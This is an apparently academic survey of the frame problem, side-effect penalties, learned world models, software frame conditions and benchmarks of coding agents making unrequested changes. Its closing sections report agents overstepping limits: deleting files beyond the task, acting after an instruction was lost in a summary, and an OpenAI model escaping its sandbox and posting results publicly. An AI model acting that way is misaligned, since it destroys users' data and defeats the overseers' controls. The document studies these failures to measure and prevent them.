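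Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, objected that the original method offers no principled way to choose *λ*. Their method raises *λ* after a bad outcome and lowers it after an acceptable one, and it replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. On coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target they had set, though someone still has to specify which outcomes are bad.

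In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapted attainable utility preservation to agents that cannot observe the whole state. He ranked low impact above usefulness, so the agent first minimises its impact and then does the task as well as it can. His results are theorems that leave the choice of auxiliary goals open.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on unrequested changes by language-model agents has mostly been about how to evaluate them. One evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with a list of permitted changes for each task. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The 12.8% figure overstates how often a successful agent does something extra, because it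 includes tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there are two. On those tasks, the goal automatically counted as met, and any change the model made before asking counted as a violation. Excluding them, the figure was 4.1%.

### Two unwritten lists

The comparison with the frame problem holds for the amount that would have to be written down. McCarthy and Hayes did not want to write an axiom for every fluent that an action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues similarly wanted to avoid a separate penalty for each thing an agent might damage, such as a vase. In both cases, researchers replaced the list with a default in favour of no change.

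But the entries on the two lists are of different kinds. A frame axiom states a fact about an action, which anyone can test by performing the action. Painting a box, for example, will show whether painting moves it. No such test will show whether a broken vase is a harm, because that depends on what people want. Suppose a robot knocks over identical vases belonging to two neighbours, one of whom had been hoping hers would get broken. The physical effects are the same, but only the other neighbour minds. As Amodei and colleagues remarked, an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

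A perfect predictor would therefore solve the frame problem but not the problem of side effects. It would correctly predict how every action affects every fluent, including what boiling water does to a cold vase, without anyone having to write axioms. A robot using it would predict that its shortest route breaks the vase, but would still take that route unless its reward penalized the damage.

Turner and colleagues came close to running this experiment in 2019. Their agents planned with perfect models of their small worlds, but the one with the starting-state baseline still blocked the pallet, and the one with the inaction baseline still put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both failed because their penalties counted the wrong changes.

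A good defense of the comparison is that a general penalty still spares the designer from listing side effects. Turner and colleagues pointed out that the alternatives were to specify a penalty for each side effect or to correct the agent after each mistake. With random auxiliary goals, their agents avoided trapping crates and bumping into people, though nobody had told them to. A designer can use such a penalty without thinking of every side effect, just as he can use the law of inertia without thinking of every non-effect. The description "a version of the frame problem" is fair if it means only that a default can replace a list.

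A default penalty on side effects will sometimes conflict with what people want. It makes a robot as careful with a vase its owner hates as with one its owner loves. This is usually less harmful than breaking a vase someone loves, since an owner who hates her vase can always break it herself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who learn the penalty from feedback. Their method could distinguish between the two owners, but someone has to give the feedback.

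Even without a list, the designer has to judge what people want when choosing the baseline. As Turner and colleagues noted, the starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited people when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way then would produce what people want, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. A better model of the conveyor belt would not show which assumption is right. The auxiliary goals involve a similar choice because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out, they protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot that can open a stiff door loses none of its options by shutting it, even if the person on the other side can't open it.

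Asking people doesn't always settle what belongs on the list either. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged whether particular changes fell within what the user had authorised. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but reached no majority on some others. A disagreement about a frame axiom, by contrast, can be settled by performing the action and observing what changes.

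## Learned world models: how they represent what stays the same

A program can learn to predict the results of actions by performing them many thousands of times, so nobody has to write down what each action changes or leaves alone. But its predictions about what stays the same may be wrong, and people can use them to limit an agent's effects only if these errors are rare enough.

### Two ways to predict the next state

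Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learners that build a world model from experience and then practise inside it. Their observations may be camera images. Instead of fluents, the model keeps two lists of numbers: *h*, which carries memory forward, and *z*, which the model draws at random to allow for uncertainty. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the third version, which in simplified notation is:

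```
memory        h_t = f( h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1) )
perception    z_t ~ q( z | h_t, x_t )
prediction    ẑ_t ~ p( z | h_t )
picture       x̂_t ~ d( x | h_t, z_t )
```

Here *x* is the observation, *a* is the action, and ~ means "drawn from". Neural networks compute *f*, *q*, *p* and *d*. While acting, the agent uses the perception line, which takes in the latest image. When it imagines a plan, it has no new images, so it uses *ẑ* in place of *z* and repeats the memory line for each imagined action. Training adjusts the networks until the pictures resemble the real images and the prediction line agrees with the perception line.

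Suppose a red box is on a shelf and the robot predicts the result of opening a door. These equations don't guarantee that the box stays on the shelf in the prediction, because the network *f* recomputes every number in *h*. The box stays there only if training has produced an *f* that carries forward the numbers representing it.

The form of *f* can make this easier. In *DreamingV2* (2022) it is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network component that mixes old values with new ones:

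```
h_t = (1 − u) · h_(t−1) + u · c
```

For each entry of *h*, *c* is a proposed new value and *u* is a number between 0 and 1. If *u* is 0, the old value carries over exactly. This is the closest Dreamer comes to a law of inertia, but *u* is an output of the trained network. If *u* were 0.01 at every step, only about 60% of the old value would remain after 50 steps.

A language model can serve as a world model too. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, write the current state and the action as a question and the next state as the answer. The model generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises

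```
log p(s′ | s, a) = sum over i of log p( token_i | s, a, earlier tokens )
```

If the question includes the line "*q* is at home", the model has to generate that line again in the answer. Language models are good at copying, but they learned to do so from data, and the formula is the same for a copied line as for a changed one.

In a hand-written theory, the designer decides which facts persist. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) uses two types of fluent to describe software agents with interchangeable tools. Whether a tool is registered is a basic fluent, which keeps its value by inertia, and whether it is ready for use is a defined fluent, which the theory derives again in every state. Dreamer recomputes all its features at each step, as if they were all defined fluents, but it uses a trained network instead of laws.

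### Building inertia back in

A designer can restore inertia by having the model predict only the changes, which a simple program then applies to the old state. This is the STRIPS update rule with learned add and delete lists.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) compared predicting a game's full next state with predicting only what changes. They tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on 31 text games. In one example, the player turns on a tap and water fills a cup in the sink. A full prediction also has to describe the stove, which the tap doesn't affect, while a prediction of the changes can leave it out.

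Wang and colleagues separated an action's direct effects from what the environment then does, such as filling the cup. They also separated the cases where nothing changes from those where something does. With rules written by a person, GPT-4 got these percentages right:

| | Nothing changes: full state, differences | Something changes: full state, differences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.5, 90.2 | 77.1, 68.4 |
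| What the environment then does | 73.8, 92.3 | 38.6, 22.2 |
| Both in one prediction | 63.5, 73.9 | 59.9, 51.6 |

When GPT-4 predicted only the differences between states, it became better at recognizing when nothing changed but worse at predicting changes. Wang and colleagues thought the more complicated output format might explain the lower accuracy on changes. This drop mostly disappeared when a language model had written the rules, so it is probably avoidable. Even with a format that assumes no change, GPT-4 was wrong in 8% to 26% of the cases where nothing changed.

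Another design gives each object its own list of numbers, and lets objects affect each other only through interactions that the model detects. A simple version is:

```
s_i′ = s_i + sum over j of g_ij · m(s_i, s_j)
```

Here *s_i* is the state of object *i*, *g_ij* is 1 if object *j* acts on it and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the resulting change. The robot's hand counts as an object. If the hand drops a vase, the vase interacts with the hand and the floor, while a cup on the table interacts with neither and stays as it was. Inertia comes from the assumption that interactions are sparse.

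*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) lists several object-based systems, including ADEPT, which keeps a probabilistic record of objects while they are out of sight. These designs still depend on finding the right objects and interactions. A scratch on the floor is not an object, so the state may have no place for it. If the model leaves out the interaction between boiling water and a cold vase, it predicts that the vase survives, as the incomplete axiom did.

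### Scoring what stays the same

Wu, Yin and colleagues returned to the text games in 2025 with a much smaller language model (1.5 billion parameters). They trained it first on a larger model's answers, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. In the table, a prediction counts as correct only if the whole state is right.

| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
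|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at the start | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After training on answers | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With an all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With a reward designed for the task | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

These columns imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always returned its input state would score about 59% overall. That is better than the small model with the all-or-nothing reward and only six points below GPT-4. The best version of the small model nearly matches GPT-4 overall, but mainly because reinforcement learning taught it to leave the state unchanged. Its accuracy rose by 45 points in cases where nothing changes and by only 10 where something does.

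Even the separate columns do not quite measure inertia. If an action only opens a cupboard, a prediction fails if it leaves the cupboard shut, which is a missed effect, or if it opens the cupboard but also moves a cup, which is a false change. Both errors lower the "something changes" score, so that score does not distinguish them. A direct test of inertia would score each unchanged fact separately.

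Their experiment with web pages comes closer. The model had to predict only which items on a page would change after an action such as a click. After training on examples, 49% of its predicted changes exactly matched real ones, and reinforcement learning raised this to 73%. The other 27% included changes that never happened and real changes that the model described wrongly.

Errors can also build up over a sequence of actions. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) tests language models on the state of small planning worlds, such as one with trucks and crates, after as many as 19 actions. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) had language models work through these sequences one action at a time, writing out the state of every object after each. On questions about the whole state, this raised GPT-4o's score from 74% to 95% in the world with the crates, but its score fell from 80% to 53% in Visitall, a world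 of connected locations.

Wu and Liu suspected that Visitall was harder because its starting state lists every connection between locations. If so, the model did worse because it had to read and rewrite these unchanging facts at every step. STRIPS was designed to avoid a similar burden.

Wu and Liu read the models' wrong answers and found that objects unrelated to an action sometimes changed state, which they related to the frame problem. The models also missed indirect effects. For example, when a block came off the top of another, their answers did not show the lower block as clear. Wu and Liu did not count these errors. They also found many wrong labels in the benchmark and could not check all of it, so small differences between scores may mean little.

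In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) turned the written rules of a game into an explicit simulator. Agents that trained on the simulator's states won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state. This is weak evidence for explicit states, though, because the winning agents had also practised the game.

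### The ball behind the screen

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, has an encoder that turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor that fills in the numbers for the hidden parts. Xie and Alanwar tested whether the predictor still represents an object that has gone out of sight. They made pairs of scenes that differed only inside a hidden region, where a ball was either still present or gone, and checked which scene the prediction was closer to.

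When a moving ball first disappeared, the medium-sized version of the model predicted "present" in 92% of scenes, but about a quarter of a second later it did so in none. For a stationary ball, the three model sizes averaged between 13% and 41%. A plain law of inertia, which copies the last visible view, would have scored 97% to 98%. The encoder could detect the ball perfectly when it was visible, so the failure was in the predictor.

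Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor on videos in which part of the view disappeared and never came back. After this training, its predictions kept a stationary ball in the scene until the end of the test. But in 77% of cases where a moving ball had been hidden for 0.8 seconds, the prediction was closest to a scene where the ball had stopped. The predictor had learned something like a law of inertia but applied it to the wrong fluent, the rolling ball's position instead of its speed.

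Both V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, a video model from NVIDIA, also lost track of a ball inside a moving box. This resembles the mistake of Dennett's first robot, which did not infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. Only 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's score for keeping a ball in a box from 5% to 100%. Its score on a standard test of intuitive physics also rose, from 84% to 93%, but training without boxes raised that score too. A good result on the standard test therefore doesn't show that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

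The scenes were simple, and Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input. Models also had problems with the more varied video in *MemoBench* (2026), which has 360 videos in which objects leave the view and return. None of the ten models tested kept the objects reliably. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have released 1.5 million training examples and a 300-question exam, in the hope that more models can learn this skill.

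Failures like these make a frame condition hard to check. If a vase behind a robot disappears from the model's prediction, the cause may be the robot's plan or only the model's poor memory.

### A route to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models on the frame problem without giving them any worked examples. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, a building that might collapse, train delays and mimosa flowers in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to suggest a route and decide which facts affect it. The model is then told that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, and it has to adjust its answer.

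ChatGPT-4o marked the answers, including its own, out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored 28 or less. Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable answers to such problems.

The test, like Dennett's story, is about relevance. Its best feature is the train delays, which don't matter until the visitor mentions the train. But there are only ten facts, all preselected, so a model can consider each in turn. That method failed for Dennett's R2D1 because it had thousands of implications to go through. The prompt also omits where the library is and which of the ten things are on the way, so no route is correct and the marks can only reflect how sensible an answer sounds.

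Oka's prompts include no questions about what an action leaves unchanged. To test that, Oka could have asked for the state of all ten things after the guide walks the visitor to the library. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show whether a model tracks what stays the same, which Wang and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

### Five changes that never happen

Suppose that a robot's learned model has 1,000 variables and that a plan has 50 steps. At each step, each variable has a 0.01% chance of changing in the prediction when it would not change in the world. If these errors are independent:

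```
expected false changes      = 1,000 × 50 × 0.0001  = 5
chance of no false changes  = 0.9999^50,000        ≈ 0.7%
```

An error rate of 0.01% is probably too optimistic. In the text games, GPT-4 failed on about 8% of the environment's steps where nothing changed, even when predicting differences. The states had about ten objects each, so if each object had ten properties and every failure came from predicting a change that did not happen, the error rate per property would be about 0.08%.

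Suppose the robot's scope of change contains ten variables and a frame condition protects the other 990. A harmless plan passes the check only if the model predicts no false change in any of the 990, and the chance of that is again about 0.7%. The robot would reject about 993 of every 1,000 harmless plans. If it kept searching until a plan passed, it would choose one for which the model happened to make no errors, and that plan might be no safer than the ones it rejected.

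The designer could relax the check to allow up to nine changes outside the scope. About 97% of harmless plans would then pass, but so would about 93% of plans that break one vase and do no other harm, because the check doesn't distinguish the real change from the false ones.

A more accurate model would help, but its error rate would have to fall to about one in a million to let 95% of harmless plans through. It may be easier to run each plan through the model five times and count only the changes that appear in at least three runs. Over 50 steps, each variable has about a 0.5% chance of a false change in any one run. The chance that any of the 990 variables shows a false change in three or more runs is about 0.1%, so nearly every harmless plan passes.

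This works only if the errors are random. If the model always predicts that opening the cupboard moves the cups, all five runs will contain that error. Repetition also doesn't reveal a real change that the model consistently fails to predict, and that error lets a harmful plan through.

Similar arithmetic applies to predictions of whole states. Wang and colleagues pointed out that if each step is right 59.9% of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row right is below 1%. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. A robot can limit these errors by observing the world after each step and restarting its predictions from there, but this can't prevent damage done by the step itself, such as a broken vase.

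A theory made of successor-state axioms does not produce false changes of this sort, however long the plan is. When its predictions are wrong, it is usually because the axioms omit an effect of some action.

### Features without names

A frame condition has to refer to the property it protects. In a hand-written theory, the owner can protect the fluent *broken(vase)*, but no entry in Dreamer's *h* has that label. A designer can try to find the vase with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to read one property from a network's internal numbers. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and their probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly.

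This lets a designer name features one at a time, but only those the designer thinks of. The scenes were also static, and a probe that works on what a model perceives may not work on what it predicts. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, half a second after a box had closed over a ball, the probe that could detect the ball from the encoder's output found it in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. A frame condition that relied on this probe would nearly always classify the ball as gone.

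A learned model also has no explicit completeness assumption and no list of causes to check. It predicts some result for every action, even if its training included nothing similar. If its data happened to include cracked glass, it may do better than the designer who forgot about boiling water, but nobody can tell by inspecting the model.

Errors are likely to concentrate on unfamiliar actions, and an average can hide this. Suppose 1% of the steps in a test are unusual, and the false-change rate is 1% on those and zero on the rest. The average is then 0.01%, as in the example above, but a plan with five unusual steps would produce about 50 false changes. Constraints can make this worse, because a planner barred from the ordinary route has to look for an unusual one.

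*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that learned models could make side effects both more likely and easier to avoid. A designer who writes a model by hand usually writes the goal too, and so knows what the goal needs to mention. Someone who receives a learned model may not know which fluents it contains, or may misunderstand them. For example, they may not know how small an object must be to count as *small*. People without training may also expect the planner to fill in an incomplete goal with common sense, as a person would.

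A general-purpose model, however, may have a fluent for the vase even if the user never thought of it when stating the goal. The planner could then detect that its plan breaks the vase, and either look for another plan or ask the user. Klassen and colleagues also suggested monitoring side effects while a plan runs, which Shakey's monitor did not do. The planner could also offer the user several different plans, since the user may foresee damage that the model cannot represent.

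Their paper reports no experiments, and the benefit depends on what the model has learned. They acknowledged that the model must also include effects that don't matter for the task. Some learned models deliberately leave those effects out. Zidan and colleagues describe MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as predicting only the quantities that matter for planning. A household robot built the same way would represent the vase only if the vase affected its reward.

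The argument about risk seems the stronger of the two for models like Dreamer, whose features have no names. A planner could still count how many features change, but the count would depend on an arbitrary vocabulary, as it did with fridgeons. A model with 10,000 variables is more likely to represent a scratch on the floor than one with 1,000, but it also predicts more false changes. At the same error rate, a 50-step plan produces 50 false changes instead of five, and the planner has to pick out the real scratch from among them.

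## Programs and software agents with a declared write set

Frame conditions are easier to check in a computer program, where everything that can change has a name. Under the definition of the programming language, a variable gets a new value only when the program assigns it one, so the list of causes is complete, unlike the list that left out boiling water. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to copy this feature of ALGOL. Software engineers still ran into the frame problem, because they specify a procedure by its results and leave the assignments to whoever writes it.

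A procedure's specification usually has a *precondition*, which must be true when a program calls the procedure, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when the procedure finishes. Suppose a procedure in a library's telephone book program has the postcondition that *q*'s number is now *n*. A procedure that enters *n* for *q* and erases everyone else's number meets this specification.

Two years after Reiter's paper on successor-state axioms, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) connected this problem with the frame problem of McCarthy and Hayes in *'. . . and nothing else changes'*. They wrote that the usual notation could not express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". Specifications written to make up for this became long and hard to revise.

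If *x*, *y* and *z* are all the variables in a program, the author of a procedure that adds 1 to *x* can still write out the whole result. Kassios gives this example, with a prime marking each new value:

```
x′ = x + 1  ∧  y′ = y  ∧  z′ = z
```

The last two parts are frame axioms. In a large program the author cannot finish the list, because other people write the rest of the program and may add variables later. The guide to OpenJML, a tool for verifying Java programs, notes that some of the caller's variables may not be visible to the procedure.

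In a longer 1995 version of their paper, Borgida and colleagues adapted explanation closure, which lists what may change each variable. OpenJML and similar tools instead list what each procedure may change, much as STRIPS does for actions.

### Two versions of a procedure

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that every procedure meets its specification before the program runs. In this example, each *Entry* holds one subscriber's number:

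```
class Entry { var number: int }

method SetNumber(q: Entry, r: Entry, n: int)
  requires q != r
  modifies q
  ensures  q.number == n
{
  q.number := n;
}
```

A second version has the same specification but a longer body:

```
{
  q.number := n;
  r.number := 0;
}
```

Both versions meet the postcondition (the *ensures* line). Dafny accepts the first and rejects the second, because *modifies q* allows assignments only to *q*'s entry. Dafny checks every assignment, so it would also reject a version that erased *r*'s number and then put it back. In this respect the clause is closer to Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* than to *restore*.

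Whoever writes *SetNumber* must satisfy the clause. Once Dafny has proved that the code does so, callers can conclude, without reading the code, that the procedure will leave all the other entries unchanged.

The caller still has to know which entries are different. Without the line *requires q != r*, *q* and *r* could name the same entry, and setting *q*'s number would then change *r*'s too.

A procedure may also change any object that it creates, according to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*. This is harmless inside a program because nothing else could have been relying on an object that did not yet exist. For data structures with hidden parts, the lecture notes *Software Specification* describe how a Dafny class can keep a set, *Repr*, of all the objects it consists of. The clause *modifies Repr* then permits changes to parts that the caller cannot see or name.

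### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes the write set part of the precondition. A specification {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if the memory satisfies *P* when the command *C* starts, *C* never tries to use an unallocated memory cell, and if *C* finishes, the memory then satisfies *Q*.

The formula *x ↦ 1* describes a memory with exactly one cell, at address *x*, containing 1. The *separating conjunction*, `P * R`, is true of a memory if we can divide its cells into two groups with none in common, so that *P* is true of one group and *R* is true of the other. The frame rule is:

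```
      {P} C {Q}
─────────────────────
  {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If we have proved the line above the bar, we may conclude the line below it. For example, let *C* be the command that stores 7 in the cell at *x*:

```
{x ↦ 1}  [x] := 7  {x ↦ 7}
```

Now suppose there is a second cell, at address *y*, which also contains 1. With *y ↦ 1* as *R*, the rule gives:

```
{x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1}  [x] := 7  {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 1}
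```

The second cell still contains 1, and nobody had to write an axiom about it. *R* could describe a million cells, and a single use of the rule would show that *R* still holds for all of them.

An ordinary "and" would not work here, because "the cell at *x* contains 1 and the cell at *y* contains 1" is also true when *x* and *y* are the same address. Storing 7 at *x* would then change what is at *y*. The separating conjunction excludes this case because no cell can be in both groups.

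The rule holds because a command may touch only the existing memory that its precondition describes. A proof of {P} C {Q} guarantees that *C* runs safely in a memory containing only the cells that *P* describes. If we add the cells that *R* describes, *C* cannot use them, because it would also have tried to use them in the smaller memory, where they are missing, and the proof excludes this. *R* is therefore still true of the added cells when *C* finishes. Any new cells that *C* allocates come from unused memory, so they cannot overlap with the old ones.

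A command that stores 7 at *x* and then 0 at *y* would fail in a memory with only the cell at *x*. No specification with the precondition *x ↦ 1* is provable for it, so the frame rule has nothing to extend.

The rule applies only if *C* does not assign to any variable that appears in *R*. If *C* made *y* refer to a different address, *y ↦ 1* could become false even though the original cell still contained 1.

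### What the proofs leave out

These proofs cover only the contents of memory. A procedure can satisfy its *modifies* clause and still take an hour to run while other programs wait for it. It can also send a copy of the telephone book over the network, unless the specification includes network messages. A *modifies* clause doesn't limit what a procedure reads either, which matters if some numbers are confidential. Separation logic is stricter, since a command needs a cell in its precondition even to read it.

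The proof also does not cover what people and other programs do with the result. If the library enters the wrong number for *q*, another program that calls *q* every night about overdue books will call a stranger instead, even though the procedure changed only *q*'s entry. As with the suitcase, a limit on direct effects does not cover their consequences.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

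A coding agent is a language model with tools for changing files and running commands. Its user can't prove beforehand what it will do, but can limit what it may change in two ways. The computer can enforce the limit through file permissions or a *sandbox*, which gives the agent's commands access to only some files. Or the user can state the limit in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it.

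A sandbox works for much the same reason as the frame rule. If a command cannot reach a file, the file stays as it was whatever the agent decides, so nobody has to predict its decisions. But permissions can express only some of the distinctions people care about. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five.

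A sandbox around that directory would not have helped, because the agent needed permission to delete files there. On a typical Unix system, making the backup read-only would not have helped either, since deleting a file changes the directory that contains it. An instruction to delete only the rubbish sets the right limit, but it doesn't prevent an agent from deleting other files.

Enforcement can also check the wrong thing. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of commands instead of their effects. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files does not stop a Python program from deleting the same files. Badly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked so much ordinary work that users switched them off, and even an active sandbox did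 not stop the agent from deleting the project files inside it.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent works as if the changes were real, and afterwards both the agent and the user can inspect what each command did to the files. The user can therefore check a frame condition against the actual changes instead of using a world model to predict them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. Holding back changes doesn't protect a password that the agent has already read, so YoloFS can also block access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it.

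Written instructions can also be turned into enforced limits. *ContextCov* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 public code repositories contain instruction files for agents, which an agent may fail to follow. Its method translates the instructions into checks that a program can run, though a mistranslated instruction would enforce the wrong limit. Models usually do not repeat a blocked call. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a program blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the model, and even for the type of rule with the highest repeat rate, models repeated the blocked call only 4.08% of the time. This figure does not include attempts to reach the same result by a different call.

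### How often agents change too much

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small jobs in copies of real code repositories and counted the changes nobody had requested. When Claude Code had to run or test a function, it left unrequested files in 79% of cases and modified existing files in 8.5%. When it had to delete files or move functions between them, it made an unrequested deletion in 12% of cases. Dafny would treat the extra files as new objects and allow them, but people share a repository, so someone has to find out whether the files are safe to remove.

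Do and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a set of written rules. The other, CODE-KIT, combined rules with special tools, such as one that can edit only a single function. They tested both with Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks, smolagents and OpenHands, which connect a model to its tools. Each cell gives the percentage of cases with no remedy, with rules, and with rules and tools.

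| Unrequested change | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Created a file | 6.7, 7.6, 0.3 | 6.4, 7.2, 2.2 |
| Modified an existing file | 5.3, 4.8, 1.7 | 15.2, 10.7, 10.1 |
| Deleted a file | 3.3, 5.0, 2.5 | 7.0, 4.5, 4.4 |
| Changed the computer's set-up | 6.5, 8.3, 7.4 | 26.2, 17.6, 16.4 |

Do and colleagues concluded that rules alone are not enough. Averaged across all their measures, rules alone made little difference, while rules and tools together cut misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. But those averages include failures that aren't side effects, such as not reading a file or not finishing the job. The evidence on unrequested changes is mixed. In OpenHands, rules alone reduced modifications and deletions almost as much as rules and tools together. The agent there could bypass the special tools by using its ordinary editor and command line, so the tools made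 careful editing easier but did not enforce it.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 tasks like the tidying job and found that the framework mattered more than the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stopped to ask before continuing. Across the three models tested in every framework, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in the other frameworks. Asking did not seem to hinder the work much, since OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the violations the automatic judge flagged were false alarms.

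Agents also exceeded their limits outside these benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes an internal model that got past its sandbox and posted results publicly, despite instructions to post them only to Slack, a messaging service. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards, and later restored limited access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions another disclosure from that month, that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September,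 better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Not knowing the scope and not keeping to it

An agent may exceed its scope because it has no correct record of that scope, or because it has one and acts against it. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code exceeded its scope in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, depending on the model. Most of the violations in these tasks therefore seem to have come from guessing the scope wrongly. However, these tasks may have been unusually sensitive to the wording. For one model, the statement made a difference of 17.1 percentage points in these tasks, but only 2.6 when other features of the tasks also varied at random.

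An agent can also lose a scope it was given. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session grows long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until it was told to. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

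Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction explains most of the deletions, but not all of them.

In wider tests, the summarising programs kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues raised this to over 90% by storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them within bounds for longer.

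Failures to keep to a known scope are harder to isolate, because an agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that doubt in *ScopeBench* with 30 security tasks that state the limit clearly and cannot be completed without crossing it. In one, the agent has to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk user can read a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket but must not change who owns it, and changing the owner is the only way to read it. The agent should try to open the ticket and stop when that fails, like the softbot that declines an order when every plan would destroy a protected file.

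Eight models stayed within the limit in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat the violation rates as an upper bound, because an agent in real use often has a permitted route to its goal. More capable models were not always worse at staying within the limit. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved more of the tasks than Sonnet 4.6 when there was no limit, and it stayed within the limit 35.6 percentage points more often when there was one.

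Zhong and colleagues found both sorts of failure in the public reports they studied. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. For example, one user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The agent ignored explicit instructions in 38 reports and lost them during a long session in 28. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so these counts do not show how common each failure is.

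The public post by OpenAI's long-horizon model is hard to classify. The benchmark's own instructions called for posting results on GitHub, so the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. That could be a mistake about the scope. Its escape from the sandbox is harder to explain this way, since being blocked is a reason to think an action is out of scope. Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, but an agent that suspects this can ask.

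An enforced limit protects a file whether the agent has forgotten the scope or is ignoring it, as long as the limit is set in the right place. When only an instruction protects the file, it matters more why the agent fails to follow it. Storing the instruction separately helps an agent that would otherwise lose it, but would have made no difference in the 13 sessions where the user had just repeated it.
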